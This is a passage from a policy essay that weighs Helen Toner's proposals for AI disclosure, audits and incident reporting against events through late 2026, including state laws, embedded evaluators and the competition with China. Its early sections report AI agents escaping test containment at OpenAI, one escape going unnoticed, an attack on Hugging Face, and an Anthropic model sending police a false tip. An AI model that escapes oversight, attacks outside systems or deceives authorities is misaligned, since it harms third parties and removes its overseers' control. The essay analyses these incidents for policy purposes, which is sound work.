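On 24 August she joined a CSIS panel on the incidents, *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. According to the event listing, the discussion covered the limits of the current reporting rules, ways to enforce them and prevent their abuse, and safe harbours from liability. Another panellist was Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI (not the Arnold who wrote with Toner for Lawfare). In a statement published by LawAI (2026), he called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployment, much as Toner had in Fortune.

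### What the law required

Toner wrote that no current policy would have forced OpenAI to alert the public or even a government body. This was correct for the United States. No federal law clearly required a report, and California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a qualifying incident | Status in December 2026 |
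|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |

The New York and Illinois laws set shorter deadlines than California's usual one but use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. Toner's "blind spot" is not total, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the companies write those assessments themselves.

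The legal position in Europe is less clear. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, and the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count.

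In October three American agencies published guidance with a much wider definition. Hoefer explains that it covers any case in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator set, whether or not this affects an outsider. It also covers near misses. OpenAI's agents would qualify from their first escape. But the guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which promises layers of controls and audits, is also voluntary. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

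In 2025 Congress considered preemption, or overriding state AI laws with federal law, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Toner was encouraged by what California did next. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she called it "a crazy turnaround" that the state had gone from an "awful" debate over an earlier bill to a panel of experts, a report and a less controversial law.

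### What her rules would have changed

Under a disclosure rule covering internal deployment, the government could have learned before the escapes that OpenAI was giving these problems to an unreleased model, and perhaps how it was isolating the test. Quarterly testing is a less obvious remedy because these models escaped during a test. More tests would teach officials more about what the models can do, but would also create more chances for this kind of accident unless the rules covered containment too. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) are mainly concerned with how such experiments are run. They fault OpenAI for inadequate controls and for leaving its agents unmonitored, and warn that a sufficiently capable model might escape the best test environment anyone can currently build.

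An auditor could have inspected those controls beforehand and confirmed the repairs afterwards. But outside firms can make mistakes too. In the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, mistakenly left the models with internet access. Irregular wasn't there as an auditor, but its mistake is a good reason to check outside firms' competence as well as their independence, which licensing is supposed to do. Whistleblower protection might have encouraged an employee to complain that nobody was watching the tests closely. It could not have exposed the second escape at OpenAI, because nobody there knew about it.

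Incident reporting would have made the most difference after the event. If the law had covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report the first escape. The agents escaped again before even a 72-hour deadline would have passed, but an investigator's questions might have led staff to look harder before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of that summer's incidents were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. A public body with legal powers could have set its own scope.

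The strongest evidence for sharing reports is that Anthropic found its own three cases only because OpenAI had published one. This also shows a weakness in any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. In July, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before such a deadline would have started. A company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report, and may look safer than one that monitors them well. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to the company running it.

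## How well does the argument stand up to objections and to events since 2024?

Toner's critics also disagree with one another. Some think her rules would come too soon, or would make the United States lose its lead over China. Others trust companies more than she does, or trust governments less. Still others think she asks for far too little.

### Rules before the science is ready

Toner (2024) told the Senate that AI companies often argue it is too early for any regulation because the science of making AI safe is still young, though she didn't name a company that held this view. The objection has some merit, because a law on safety testing has to specify a test and a passing mark, and by Toner's own account researchers had agreed on neither. In an interview recorded in September 2025, she told 80,000 Hours that policymakers should avoid repeating GDPR, the European privacy law. She thought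 its rules had unintended effects because they were out of touch with the technology.

Toner replies that the companies don't wait for the science either. AI systems already affect hundreds of millions of people, and the companies keep finding the money and talent to build more capable ones, so a government that waits leaves the decisions to the companies. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks waiting is the cautious choice, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is sensible. The objection applies mainly to audits and very little to disclosure, since a company can describe its tests regardless of what they prove.

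Two years later the science is still immature. MacCarthy and Beier say that alignment, getting AI models to do what people intend, is an unsolved problem. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong. They treat these gaps in knowledge as a reason to regulate, and want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for such experiments.

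Waiting might not produce agreement anyway. Toner told 80,000 Hours about a CSET workshop on automating AI research, where people with opposing views struggled to find predictions on which they differed. Those who expected AI to run into limits thought fast progress meant it would reach those limits sooner, while those who expected progress to explode saw each setback as a problem the next fix would solve. If experts can fit almost any evidence to their existing views, a government that waits for them to agree may wait until the question no longer matters.

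### The competition with China

Sam Altman warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said two years earlier that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". If advanced AI brings military and economic power, even a well-designed safety rule could leave a country worse off if other countries don't adopt it too.

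Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. Much of China's progress came from reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so they argued that its developers would slow down if the leaders did, like a cyclist coasting in a slipstream. Chinese labs also depended on American chips. Toner and her co-authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones.

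Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than American ones. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have required them to verify that their training data was true. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

The estimate that Chinese AI is two to three years behind American AI is out of date. By September 2025 Toner called it "clearly not right anymore" and suggested six to 12 months. The smallest gap she knew of was three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. The Washington Examiner says in *The US-China AI war heats up* that China has nearly caught up, often by "highly suspicious means".

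One of those means is probably distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, the slipstream image was a good one, although Chinese developers are now much closer to the American leaders.

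The point about chips has held up better. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10. In 2023 Toner and her co-authors noted that Chinese labs could legally rent advanced chips from American cloud providers. In November 2026 a new American rule began to restrict such access through data centres abroad. The Business Times reports (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026) that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

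So Toner can no longer tell Congress that China is years behind. She told 80,000 Hours that she still thinks China is no reason to leave AI unregulated. That conclusion now depends mostly on another claim in her testimony, that well-targeted rules needn't slow American companies down. A two-week delay to each new model would be less than 2% of a lead of two and a half years, but about 8% of a six-month lead. A licensing review that held up development for six months would use up the smaller lead. The China objection is therefore weak against a duty to report incidents, but fairly strong against some of the tougher rules that other people want.

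Toner also doubts that the United States and China are in a race, since a race has a finish line and AI may not have one. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether the United States was on track to stop China from taking its best models at the last minute, she answered "No". If a rival can steal the best model, being first is worth less, and there is less reason to take risks to get there.

### Better safeguards, and a pledge that Anthropic dropped

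Even if Toner is right about what went wrong at OpenAI in 2023, other companies could learn from it and govern themselves better. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

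Other voluntary measures from the same autumn come closer to fixing one weakness of OpenAI's old board, its reliance on the chief executive for information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given staff of the evaluator METR much the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI described a similar scheme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had joined its nonprofit board in September.

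| Arrangement | What it provides | What can stay private | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Work inside the company within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI could presumably let the agreements lapse |
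| Christiano on OpenAI's board | A director's vote and a seat on the safety and security committee | Directors owe the organisation confidentiality | He could resign, or lose his seat as Toner did |

METR's staff can look for themselves instead of asking Sam Altman or another company's chief executive, which is a real improvement. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the model Toner had suggested that summer. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

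METR has shown that an evaluator can bluntly criticize a company that cooperates with it. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so it can't yet give the public much assurance as the models improve.

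Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This supports Toner's case for letting outsiders see confidential material. It also means that even a narrow power to redact can give readers too favourable an impression.

Christiano makes only modest claims for his new role. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He thinks companies can do a lot on their own, including slowing development where necessary, but that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. He also wants outsiders to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior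 and results". These views are compatible with both joining a board and agreeing with most of what Toner says about boards.

The best evidence against relying on voluntary measures is that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Toner's 2024 testimony had listed among its examples of if-then commitments. Anthropic broke no law by changing the policy. A commitment to pause is most valuable when the company would lose a lot by pausing, but a company that can rewrite the commitment can do so before then.

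Companies do sometimes stop even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED, which also published *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). But the pause followed a public embarrassment, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

Toner does not appear to have replied in print to the argument that embedded evaluators make regulation less necessary. Her comments to 80,000 Hours about OpenAI's restructuring, made while it was still under negotiation, suggest how she might reply. She credited watchdog groups and the state attorneys general for the company's decision to leave the nonprofit in control, but worried that the same people, including Altman, were on both sides of the deal. She also wanted the mission to remain the directors' main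 legal duty. She pointed out that an ordinary public benefit corporation may pursue a social mission but may also choose to maximise profit.

### A testing centre close to the White House

Toner's proposals need a competent and reasonably honest government. In *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1990s book whose ideas Toner often recommends, Virginia Postrel argues that prosperity comes from decentralised trial and error, and that people who try to prevent every problem in advance end up with central control. The worry for AI is that officials might use safety rules to protect favoured companies, punish others or bury findings they dislike.

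Recent events in Washington give some support to this worry. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is supposed to assess the safety of new AI models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

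A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific account. According to The Information, a news website, three senior CAISSI officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

The government hired a new director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

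President Trump has meanwhile left AI companies mostly to police themselves. In December 2025 he signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI. In September 2026 he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the White House accord, which he called "almost a constitution". His administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply. KQED reported that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted. In this case, officials are more likely to learn something alarming and neither publish it nor act on it than to have too much power over companies, which is what people who fear government abuse usually picture.

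Toner shares more of this distrust than her reputation as an advocate of regulation suggests. Two of her 2025 essays in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, are partly warnings to people who fear AI as much as she does. One of them, "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI", from May, borrows "dynamist", Postrel's term for people who favour openness and experiment. Toner told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety think the danger would be easier to manage if only a few companies or governments could build advanced AI. She sees the logic, but thinks small groups with enormous power have usually been bad for everyone else. She also warned that even well-meant strict rules can shut out newcomers and protect the largest companies. Asked how to avoid both dangers, she said, "I don't really know."

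"Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse", from April, argues against trying to stop the spread of dangerous models the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first company to reach a new level of capability needs huge amounts of computing power, but a few years later many groups can reach it cheaply. Preventing that would mean restricting who may own chips and monitoring what people do with them. Toner thinks this would be authoritarian and would fail anyway.

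She would prefer to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. If AI will soon help amateurs make known biological weapons, for example, governments could use that time to strengthen biodefence and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Wiblin objected that there may be no good defence against an engineered pandemic. Toner accepted that the approach might fail, especially if the buffer is short, and said it was designed to address misuse, not AI that escapes human control.

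Disclosure fits this outlook better than most regulation because it gives officials information without letting them choose who may build AI. But it only helps if officials are free to use what they learn. The situation at CAISI is a strong reason to publish as much as possible and send the rest to more than one office. Toner has not explained how to protect a testing agency from the White House, which now looks like a serious omission.

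### Too little, or written by the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the rate at which the best models improve. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

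Martin calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone and let the others take advantage. Investors also make slowing down harder. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Toner described similar commercial pressure to the Senate in 2024, and the companies' leaders now accept much of her account.

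Some experts and former government evaluators doubted the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI, telling the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The companies may well get that chance. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

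In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations had already expected, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that industry and the administration would settle on something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. It argued that the body's success would depend on how they designed it. Comparing a purely voluntary scheme to FINRA makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it.

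Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that something has to make AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions. Toner would presumably agree, since she wanted a federal authority to license auditors. But a version of his complaint applies to disclosure alone, which may do no more than give legal standing to whatever a company was already doing.

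Others would go much further. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, whose work Toner praised in her testimony, proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If they are right about the danger, requiring companies to report on it would do little to reduce it.

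Toner replied to 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety too often reject anything short of a complete solution, which she called "really mistaken". She expects surprises, so she wants governments to be able to see what is happening and to have several measures ready. Her example was nuclear weapons, where a treaty and a large monitoring system reduced the danger without ending it. She welcomed California's SB 53 but admitted that it might do less good than the stricter bill Governor Newsom had vetoed.

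This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it assumes there will be time for a second step. California took a year to pass a milder law after the veto. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI will be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take from several months to several years. Toner hasn't said what finding in a company's report should lead Congress to start licensing developers, or lead anyone to stop them.
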